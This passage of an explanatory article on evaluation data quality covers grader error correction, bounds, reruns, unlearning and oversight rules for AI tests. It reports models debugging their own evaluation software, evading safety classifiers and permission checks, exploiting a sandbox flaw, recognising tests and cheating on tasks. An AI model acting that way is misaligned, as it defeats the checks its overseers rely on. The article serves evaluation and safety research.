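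An evaluator can estimate r, the correlation between the two checks' misses, by planting defects and counting how many each check misses and how many both miss. If each check misses 20 of 100 planted defects, and both miss the same 12, r is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. This estimate is rough because there are so few shared misses.

### Models that repair their own tests

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

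Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular if it relies partly on tests run on software the model had helped to repair. But Anthropic also studied the model's internal activity and its behaviour in real use, and those studies depend less on that software.

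The company warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards, but did not describe them.

Even a model with no hidden goals could bias a test by repairing it. If staff ask it to investigate only its failures, it will fix the grading errors that lowered its score and leave those that raised it. This can bias the results even if every repair is correct, just as one-sided checking biases decisions about which test items to exclude.

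Errors in test software can also last a long time when people are in charge. Gray Swan, an outside company, tests how well Claude models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan found an error affecting earlier system cards. A default setting had changed, so runs of recent models labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning mode. Even if the transcripts were complete and the grades correct, the results came from a different configuration from the one on the label.

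### Making the checks more independent

Each role causes a different kind of error, so no single remedy covers them all. For grading, the evaluator can use judges from developers other than the one under assessment and hide each transcript's source. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest considering how well judges agree when choosing a panel. This could backfire, because judges may agree because they share a mistake. The number of known defects they miss together is a better guide.

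Freezing the test software before the final runs prevents a model, or anyone else, from adjusting it in response to the results. If a serious bug forces a change, a person who understands the change should approve it. The evaluator can then grade the stored transcripts with both versions and read every attempt whose verdict changed. This would confirm correct repairs but would not reveal false passes that both versions accept, so someone also has to read a sample of the passes. Freezing Gray Swan's code would not have prevented its error, because the default had changed in Anthropic's interface. Evaluators also need to record the settings that each run actually used.

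Human labels provide a standard that does not come from another model. The sample people review has to include transcripts that every automated judge passed, because only those can reveal defects that all the judges missed. Reviewers should not see the judges' verdicts. Estimating how common a defect is also requires a random sample large enough to catch rare cases. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands from targeted tests and other sources. They chose which transcripts to read in various ways, which helps find problems but makes it harder to estimate how common they are.

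Human labels do little to address a model's ability to recognise tests, because human reviewers see the same good behaviour as the automated judges. Evidence from real use is more helpful. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks switched off. This figure does not depend on staged scenarios, but it includes only what the monitoring caught, and everyday work may seldom prompt dangerous behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic combined monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and research on the model's internal activity.

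Outside testing has caught problems that Anthropic's own evaluations missed. While testing Fable 5.1, a partner noticed the model using a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. The partner then looked back and found that Fable 5 had used the same flaw. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it shows that a problem in an earlier model's transcripts can go unnoticed until a later model repeats it.

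However, outside evaluators often have limited time and access. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi points out that the evaluator METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model. He suspects that METR could run few tests, and one of the findings he quotes is only that Anthropic reported better results on AI research tasks. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called for independent evaluators "with real authority" in response to the news that Opus 4.6 had debugged its own tests. Such evaluators would also need their own test software and judges, because rerunning the developer's tests with the developer's tools could reproduce the same errors.

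## What can be recovered after a defect is found?

Test results are sometimes still useful when a defect is found afterward. The table lists an evaluator's options, roughly in the order to consider them. The first two require few resources and can restore the full result. Rerunning tasks takes time and computing power, and the last three options mean losing some of the evidence.

| Option | What it can cure | What it cannot cure |
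|---|---|---|
| Regrade stored transcripts | A grader that misreads answers or checks the wrong thing | Broken tools, misleading questions |
| Correct the reference answers, then regrade | A wrong or incomplete answer key | Misleading questions |
| Rerun the affected tasks | Broken tools, wrong settings, faulty instructions, leaked files | Memorised answers, recognition of the test |
| Exclude the affected tasks | Any defect confined to known tasks | A defect that could be anywhere |
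| Report bounds | Nothing, but they show how much the defect could matter | – |
| Withdraw the result | Nothing, but people stop relying on it | – |

### Regrading stored transcripts

Regrading can greatly change a result. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a faulty scoring program for SARA, a set of questions about tax law. The program accepted only 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers. When a corrected program regraded the same answers against the same reference answers, it accepted 87 to 91 per model.

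*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a harder case. Chen ran four AI agents through 4,320 customer-service conversations in τ-bench, and they appeared to succeed in 94.3% of them. τ-bench compares the final database with the one that the reference solution would produce. To produce the second, its grading function runs the reference solution in the same database, and it doesn't undo the changes afterwards. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't read the database again. But Chen's software graded each conversation a second time, which compared the reference solution's result with itself, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

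Chen could not reproduce the conversations, partly because the provider did not offer unchanging versions of the models. Instead, Chen repeated every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals exactly, and the 137 conversations that the fault could not have affected kept their grades. The corrected success rate was 65.5%.

The fault had not affected all agents equally. Their rates fell by 24 to 34 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, about nine points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. Its original lead had been only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, so the old grades were never enough to tell which agent was best.

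This repair was possible only because Chen had kept every tool call. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested what happens when part of the record is missing. Without screenshots, two AI judges changed 12 and 13 verdicts respectively, and found only about half as many attempts that the original grader had wrongly failed.

### Rerunning affected tasks

If a model received the wrong question, its old answer may be no evidence of how it would have answered the right one. In January 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI dealt with both grading errors and question errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that one problem had a faulty grader, so staff regraded the stored solutions and gave five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for it. Another had an error in the problem statement, so staff had to run models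 on it again. A third was not worded as intended, and several models had correctly answered the question as written.

A rerun should use the same model version, settings and software as the original test. If the developer has retired that version, the new result describes a different system. The evaluator also has to rerun both the passes and the failures on the affected tasks. If a model solves a task half the time, rerunning only its failures would raise its apparent success rate to 75%.

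### Excluding tasks or reporting bounds

Suppose a developer restricts any model that passes at least 75% of 500 dangerous tasks. A model passes 350, or 70%. The developer then finds that 50 of the tasks are defective, including 20 that the model passed.

Excluding the 50 defective tasks leaves 330 passes out of 450, or 73.3%. This is a good estimate for the full set only if the model would have passed about the same share of those 50 if they had worked. That may be untrue, since complicated tasks have more parts that can break.

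The developer can avoid this assumption by calculating the lowest and highest possible results:

lowest = passes on sound tasks / all tasks = 330/500 = 66%

highest = (passes on sound tasks + defective tasks) / all tasks = 380/500 = 76%

These bounds narrow if the developer knows whether the defect causes false passes or false failures. A broken tool might cause only false failures, so the 20 passes would still be valid. A leaked answer might cause only false passes, so the 30 failures would still be valid.

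| Treatment | Result | Decision at a limit of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the defects | 70% | No restriction |
| Exclude the 50 tasks | 73.3% | No restriction |
| Bounds with no assumption | 66% to 76% | Undecided |
| Bounds if the defect causes only false failures | 70% to 76% | Undecided |
| Bounds if the defect causes only false passes | 66% to 70% | No restriction |

To reach the limit, the model would have to pass at least 45 of the 50 defective tasks if they were in working order. If it had a 73.3% chance of passing each one independently, the probability would be about 0.3%. The developer could find out whether the model reaches the limit by repairing and rerunning the 50 tasks. If that is impossible, the cautious choice is to use the upper bound and restrict the model. In a test of good behaviour, where a model must score at least 75% before release, the cautious choice is to use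 the lower bound.

*AgentEval* (2026) derives bounds of this kind and explains that they require a definite true outcome for each unresolved attempt and correct grades on the others. Such bounds also leave out random error. If the 500 tasks are a sample of a wider range of dangerous work, the 73.3% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) uses bounds to rate how well online shops work with AI shopping agents. Two shops each scored 50 out of 100 on the tests the testing software could complete. One had blocked the software from its offer and policy pages, so the completed tests covered only 15% of the assessment and the bounds were 7.5 to 92.5. For the other, the tests covered 90% and the bounds were 45 to 55. The researchers withhold a shop's rank when coverage is low, because otherwise a shop could benefit from hiding its worst pages.

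Exclusion can also deal with contamination if the evaluator knows when each answer became public. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer set of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Epoch AI plans to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will probably be harder than average, so scores from different years will not be directly comparable.

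The evaluator should withdraw the result when nobody can tell which tasks are affected, or when the bounds are too wide to support any decision. A public warning is a useful first step. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said that corrected scores would follow after people had checked them.

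### Correcting for a grader's error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can correct the overall pass rate without finding the individual errors. As before, a is the share of failures that the grader wrongly passes and b is the share of successes that it wrongly fails. Rearranging the measurement model gives:

p = (observed − a) / (1 − a − b)

People have to grade a sample of answers to estimate a and b, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of the corrected rate:

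standard error = √[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + p²b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)

Here n is the number of answers in the test, m₀ is the number of wrong answers used to estimate a, and m₁ is the number of correct answers used to estimate b. The table applies both formulas to an observed rate of 70% on 500 tasks, with m₀ and m₁ both equal to 100.

| a | b | 1 − a − b | Corrected rate | 95% margin of error | Corrected rate if a is really 0.05 higher |
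|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 72.2% | ±6 points | 70.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 66.7% | ±11 points | 63.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 66.7% | ±51 points | 50.0% |

The last two graders lead to the same corrected rate, but the figure for the worse one is almost useless because dividing by 0.15 multiplies every error in the numerator by nearly seven.

The judge that Im tested on customer-service conversations was worse still. It passed about 96% of all conversations, including 92% of the failures (a = 0.92), and rejected 3% of the successes (b = 0.03). The correction gives a success rate of 0.04/0.05, or 80%, but people judged only about 57% of the conversations successful. Small differences in the inputs can produce that gap.

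The correction also fails when a judge reports no faults. *Catching One in Five* describes such a batch and concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the conversations.

Correcting results for a grader's error rates works much better when the grader is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others, so 1 − a − b was 0.84, where a and b are its two error rates. The researchers then corrected its results for 65,704 pairs, assuming that its error rates were the same throughout.

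That assumption is risky when comparing models, because a judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. For one judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
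|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind with high confidence. PPI++ takes the share of a model's answers that people marked correct in a sample and adjusts it using the judge's grades, giving those grades less weight when the judge is poor. Here it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

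### Repairing only the surprising results

Checking only doubtful results biases repairs just as it biases exclusions. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks, and reviewers check 100 of its passes and 100 of its failures at random. They find that 6 of the passes and 14 of the failures have the wrong grade. At those rates, the full set would contain about 21 false passes and 21 false failures. The errors cancel out, and the corrected rate is still 70%. If the reviewers had checked only failures, they would have raised the rate to 371/500, or 74.2%.

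Checking both kinds gives a correction that does not divide by 1 − a − b:

corrected rate = observed × share of passes confirmed + (1 − observed) × share of failures overturned

In the example this is 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.14, or 70%. It stays fairly precise even with a poor grader, but people have to check a new sample for every model.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) gives a real example of regrading on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult to classify. When researchers accepted additional correct labels but kept the old ones, the top score among 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Regrading this way can only raise scores. When they also removed wrong labels, one model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost credit for 13% of its original successes, where it had matched labels for objects that were not in the picture.

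Choosing items by disagreement has a similar effect. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test of whether models can identify the meaning of a word in context. Models ranked the 4,917 items by how strongly they disputed the existing labels, and experts reviewed the most disputed ones. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. As with the TheoPhysEval recheck, this method would rarely find wrong labels that the models agreed with, so the study suggests also reviewing a random sample of undisputed items to estimate how many errors remain.

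Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff found the January errors while evaluating a record-breaking run by GPT-5.2 Pro, whose score then rose. For the problem with the faulty statement, they reran only models that had scored above 10%. This saved money, and the weaker models would probably have failed the problem anyway, but they had no chance to gain the two points it was worth.

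Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative, but a later full audit found errors in 42%.

### Repaired benchmarks and model rankings

Epoch AI released the repaired FrontierMath in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338. All scores rose, but *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the new rankings as similar to the old ones.

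Rankings also changed little on the repaired version of Humanity's Last Exam. All seven models for which Zhai and colleagues report scores gained between 8 and 12 points, and the only change in order was that two tied models separated. On the questions with a corrected problem or answer, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from second to third. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, but the Qwen model in the comparison gained 8.2 points, slightly less than average.

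The experts could not settle 689 questions. Treating these as unknown would give each model a range of possible scores about 28 points wide on the full exam, which is more than the 19-point gap between the best and worst of the seven models. The repair removed many errors, but the total scores still depend on questions that may have no sound answer.

Repairs to BIRD, a test of turning ordinary questions into database queries, had a much larger effect on rankings. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) corrected every error they found in 100 randomly chosen questions, regardless of how agents had answered, and then retested 16 agents. Relative changes in score ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise, and some agents moved by as many as nine places. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

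With only 100 questions, agents a few points apart can easily swap places, so the exact new order is uncertain. But a 19-point gain is too large to dismiss. The order may have changed because developers used the original questions to improve their agents, and some agents adapted to the mistakes.

Repairs can also create defects. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions. An evaluator should therefore check repaired items as thoroughly as new ones and retest every model on them before comparing scores.

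### Recovering from bad training data

An evaluator who finds a bad task can recalculate the pass rate without it, but a developer can't subtract a bad document from a trained model, because each training step starts from the parameters that all the earlier steps produced.

The most reliable fix is to remove the bad data and retrain the model from the beginning, but the developer then pays for the whole training run twice. A cheaper option is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. If a 100-day run first used the bad data on day 80, the developer can go back to the end of day 79 and repeat only the last 21 days. If the run used the bad data from the first day, no checkpoint predates it and the developer has to start over. Developers therefore need to record when the model trained on each batch of data as well as where the data came from.

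Returning a model to an earlier checkpoint repairs that model, but not any data it helped produce or the student models trained on that data. The developer also has to test the new version, because results for the discarded one no longer apply.

Unlearning is meant to avoid this expense. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) defines it as removing the influence of chosen data without retraining from scratch. Developers can disrupt how a model processes a subject, as Glarou and Jaggi did, or train the model to do worse on the unwanted material.

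So far, many unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge more than they remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test for this. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on some of them, and ask about the rest. If the other facts come back, the model must have retained them, because the fine-tuning did not include them. In earlier experiments by Deeb and Roger, leading methods had recovery rates above 88%. The 2026 study's method left models with markedly less knowledge of hacking after this kind of fine-tuning, so results may improve.

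Ordinary training can undo unlearning even without an attacker, so the risk also applies to developers repairing accidental defects. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures largely to syntax, so later training data may restore unwanted knowledge without mentioning its subject.

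Unwanted behaviour can return in the same way. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), a paper on stopping image-processing models from describing things that are not there, warns that a little fine-tuning on the original bad data can quickly restore the fault. A developer who relies on unlearning should therefore repeat the relevant tests after every later round of training, even if that round has a different purpose. If the fault could cause serious harm, returning to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the bad data is much safer than unlearning.

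## Who decides whether data are good enough, and what do the rules require?

After the repairs, someone has to decide what the data can be used for. It may be the team that made the data, another group in the same company, an outside evaluator or a public body.

| Who decides | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The team that made the data | Knows the tasks, software and past faults | Wants its work to count, and has a deadline |
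| An internal reviewer | Can see confidential material and did not build the test | Works for the company that wants to release the model |
| An outside evaluator | Does not profit from sales of the model | Needs the developer's permission for access, and often for publication |
| A regulator or public institute | Answers to the public, and may have legal powers | May have built the test itself, and may fear blame for a missed danger more than for a false alarm |

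The team that ran a test can act fastest to exclude flawed data. For example, Anthropic left τ²-bench's airline tasks out of its own results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet fixed policy loopholes that Anthropic had reported.

For more dangerous abilities, Anthropic used an internal reviewer. Three teams tested Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings, and a fourth, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the summary. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the final decision about which safeguards the model needed.

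*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and most policies left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The study scored only written commitments, so some companies may do more than they have published.

Outside evaluators have less reason to favour a release, but they are not fully independent. METR disclosed that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

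### Separating data sign-off from the release decision

If the same person decides whether the data support a claim and whether to release the model, their wish to release it can influence their judgment of the data. An executive facing a launch deadline has a reason to accept weak evidence of safety and look hard for faults in evidence of danger.

A separate data reviewer could approve or refuse the data for each stated use, ideally before learning whether the result exceeds the limit. The executive could still release the model after a refusal, but could not cite the refused data as evidence that the model is safe.

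A separate reviewer might have helped in the assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic once treated a model as unable to replace a junior researcher if it fell short of certain scores. Opus 4.6 had reached most of those scores, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. Five first gave answers suggesting that the model could do the job. Staff contacted those five, who either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the end, none of the 16 believed that it could do the job. The five clarifications may be correct, but following up only surprising answers can bias a survey in the same way that it biases repairs. A separate reviewer could have insisted on asking all 16 the same follow-up questions.

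### A conclusion withheld

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model recognised its tests. Apollo received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no extreme misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time. In a summary that Apollo co-wrote, Anthropic reports that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

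So time was also part of the reason. Anthropic had released the model by 6 February. Counting Apollo's work as a test that found no problems would be the mistake that ATLAS avoids by excluding unreviewed data by default.

UK AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. It saw no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently in real use. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, in 2.3% of interactions compared with 11.0%. But it was better at recognising tests. When AISI asked the models which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%.

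A third outside group reviewed Anthropic's argument instead of testing the model afresh. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades each objection by its effect on the report's conclusion:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the conclusion.
- A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion.

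METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of the report's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

Two of METR's entries concern defective data. Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. After Anthropic described further scans and a basic human check of the missing 4%, METR lowered a related issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed faults in a test of whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task, and said that the true score was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in other experiments.

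METR reviewed the March version of the report after the model had been in public use for weeks, and says it would have been less confident without that experience. A reviewer deciding before release could not have had this evidence.

### The cyber range with a setup error

In the Zero Energy test, AISI, a public body, both made the data and judged them. It designed the simulated network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. To succeed, they had to recover the hashed password of an administrator in the simulated company's research network.

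The router error let them skip the outer machines by faking connections that seemed to come from inside the network, as Help Net Security explains. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review had missed the error.

AISI disclosed the fault and narrowed its conclusion, without withdrawing the result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. What the runs can support depends on the claim:

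| Claim | Support from the runs |
|---|---|
| The models can take over this hardened network once they can reach its internal systems | Strong: 23 successes in 23 completed runs |
| They can break in from outside | None, because the router error let them skip that step |
| They can evade a security team | None, because nobody was defending the network |
| They could do the same to a typical large company | Weak: the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and an important Windows protection was off |

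The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for the first claim, since better software around the model, a larger budget or human help could all improve its performance. It does not fit the second claim, because extra access can make a model look better at breaking in than it is.

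The error probably had little effect on OpenAI's safety rating. Under the company's policy, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack "end-to-end" against hardened targets, given only a general goal. It is debatable whether an attack that starts with internal access counts as end-to-end. But OpenAI had said in August, when Astra was still in development, that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a danger relies less on any single test than one that waits for proof.

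### What laws and standards require

Five documents are especially relevant to the quality of evaluation and training data. Only the first is itself binding law.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Companies must also identify gaps or shortcomings that would prevent compliance and work out how to fix them. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so companies need to check the amended timetable. A general-purpose model does not become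 high-risk under the Act just because it is good at hacking, so Article 10 does not directly govern most of the tests described so far.

**The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI**, published in July 2025, is closer to those tests. Signing is voluntary, but Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties for models that pose systemic risks. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The code's safety chapter calls for evaluations that are internally valid, informative about the world outside the test, and reproducible. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. If 5% of transcripts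 had a defect, five random samples would miss it 77% of the time, so the minimum can show what a test looks like but is too small for an audit.

**ISO/IEC 5259** is a series of voluntary international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. The first four parts appeared in 2024 and the fifth in 2025. They cover terms, measures, management requirements, processes and governance. An organisation that claims to follow the series must manage data quality systematically, but it chooses its own measures and targets to suit its purpose.

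NIST released **draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations** (AI 800-2) for public comment in January 2026. It gives voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

**The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Data Quality Management Guidebook*** (version 1.02, 14 May 2026) is also advice. It states that it is not legally binding and that following it does not guarantee compliance with any law or standard. Its principles include making data fit for their purpose, weighing quality against cost, and accepting that errors will occur. For high-risk uses, it recommends particular care over where the data came from, whether they are representative or biased, and whether they can be audited.

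| Document | Defect records | Severity grades | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Partly: companies must identify shortcomings that prevent compliance | Not required | No rule for single defects, but a system that fails Article 10 may not go on sale |
| EU code of practice | Not required as such; companies document methods, results and samples | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | General quality management | Left to the organisation | Left to the organisation |
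| NIST AI 800-2 | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| Japan AISI guidebook | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

None of the five therefore requires a developer to keep a record like ATLAS's for a dangerous-capability test, or to exclude data with a named defect. But under California's SB 53, a large developer that wrote such a rule into its own safety framework might have to follow it. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. However, this also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

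### One case through a complete gate

Suppose a developer tests a new model once on each of 200 dangerous tasks, and has promised to restrict any model that completes at least 20% of them, or 40 tasks. The model completes 30, or 15%. The details below are also invented.

Every attempt starts marked as unchecked. Scanners search all transcripts, and people read the flagged ones along with random samples of passes and failures. They find five defects, and no attempt has more than one of the first four.

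| Defect | Attempts affected | Passes if every affected grade changed | Severity | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file server was down | 24 failures | 54 | Critical | Yes, by rerunning |
| Another company's simulator crashed | 8 failures | 38 | Significant | Not until next month |
| The grader rejected correct answers that ended in a space | 6 failures | 36 | Significant | Yes, by regrading |
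| The agent copied a readable answer | 4 passes | 26 | Significant | Yes, by removing the file and rerunning |
| Timestamps are missing | 50, mixed | 30 | Minor | No need |

**Severity.** The developer adapts METR's scale. A defect is critical if it could move the result across the limit by itself, significant if it could do so only in combination with others, and minor if it cannot affect a grade. These ratings depend on the result. If the model had passed only 4 tasks, the file server failure could have raised the total to 28 at most, so it would not be critical. The people who record defects therefore list only the affected attempts, which they can do without knowing the total, and a program works out the severity later.

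A veto rule written before the test excludes any attempt with a broken tool or a copied answer until someone fixes the problem. The rule removes 36 attempts, including 4 passes.

The quality score is the average of three measures: complete transcripts (1.00), readable files (0.99) and agreement between two graders (0.95). It is 0.98, the same as in the developer's previous test. The score would have been high even if nobody had noticed the file server. The reviewer uses it only to check for sudden drops in quality, and it cannot override a veto.

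Staff correct the grader and regrade every attempt, which changes six failures to passes and leaves the existing passes unchanged. They then rerun the 24 tasks that needed the file server, and the model passes five. They also rerun the four tasks that had readable answers, with those answers removed, and the model passes one.

| Stage | Passes | Attempts counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | 30 | 200 | 15.0% |
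| After the veto | 26 | 164 | 15.9% |
| After regrading | 32 | 164 | 19.5% |
| After the reruns | 38 | 192 | 19.8% |
| Bounds, with the 8 simulator tasks unknown | 38 to 46 | 200 | 19% to 23% |

The data reviewer reports to the board, not to the head of product. The reviewer approves the data for estimating how many of these tasks the model can complete with its safeguards off, but refuses to approve them as evidence that the model is below the limit. The reviewer also states in the sign-off that the checks caught 17 of 20 planted defects, so they probably missed some real ones.

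The chief executive restricts the model because the developer's policy is to use the upper bound for dangerous abilities. The published statement gives a range of 19% to 23% for these 200 tasks. If the tasks are treated as a sample of a wider range of dangerous work, random error adds about six percentage points in either direction, which the statement also reports. It includes a date for rerunning the last eight tasks. Two passes among them would bring the model to the limit. If the model passes them at the same rate as the others, it has about an even chance of passing at least two.

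The first grades, the vetoed data and even the regraded data would all have put the model below the limit. But the final result is so close to the limit that the developer may be restricting a model that its own rule would allow. The random error is much larger than the gap between 39 passes and 40, so requiring more testing whenever a result is near the limit would make sense.

### Delay and discarded results

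A strict quality check can delay information that people need. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months in cyber ability. If AISI had held the Zero Energy result for six weeks to fix the router and repeat the test, the delay would have used up a quarter to a third of the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a pause of that length, which began after AI agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August, paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and was able to resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October. It paused for security reasons rather than data quality, but evaluators still lost testing time.

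Approving data for one use at a time avoids much of the delay. AISI could warn the public about what the models did from inside the network and leave the question of outside attacks for the next version of the test. A developer can also decide in advance whether a model stays restricted while data are on hold. If it does, a slow review delays the product but does not expose anyone to the danger. If the default is instead to release the model unless the data pass review, a company could get its release by letting the review drag on.

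Some corrections can wait until after release. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better detector found 11 unintended solutions in multi-agent runs. With the leaks removed, the model still solved 8 of the 11 problems. A public changelog is enough for an error of that size in a test of web search, but it would be a poor remedy for an error that had hidden a dangerous ability, because people would already be using the model when the correction appeared.

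The more serious objection is that a quality gate gives people a respectable way to discard results they dislike, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the length of task the model could handle at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The second estimate is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. A developer that wanted to seem safe could report only the first estimate.

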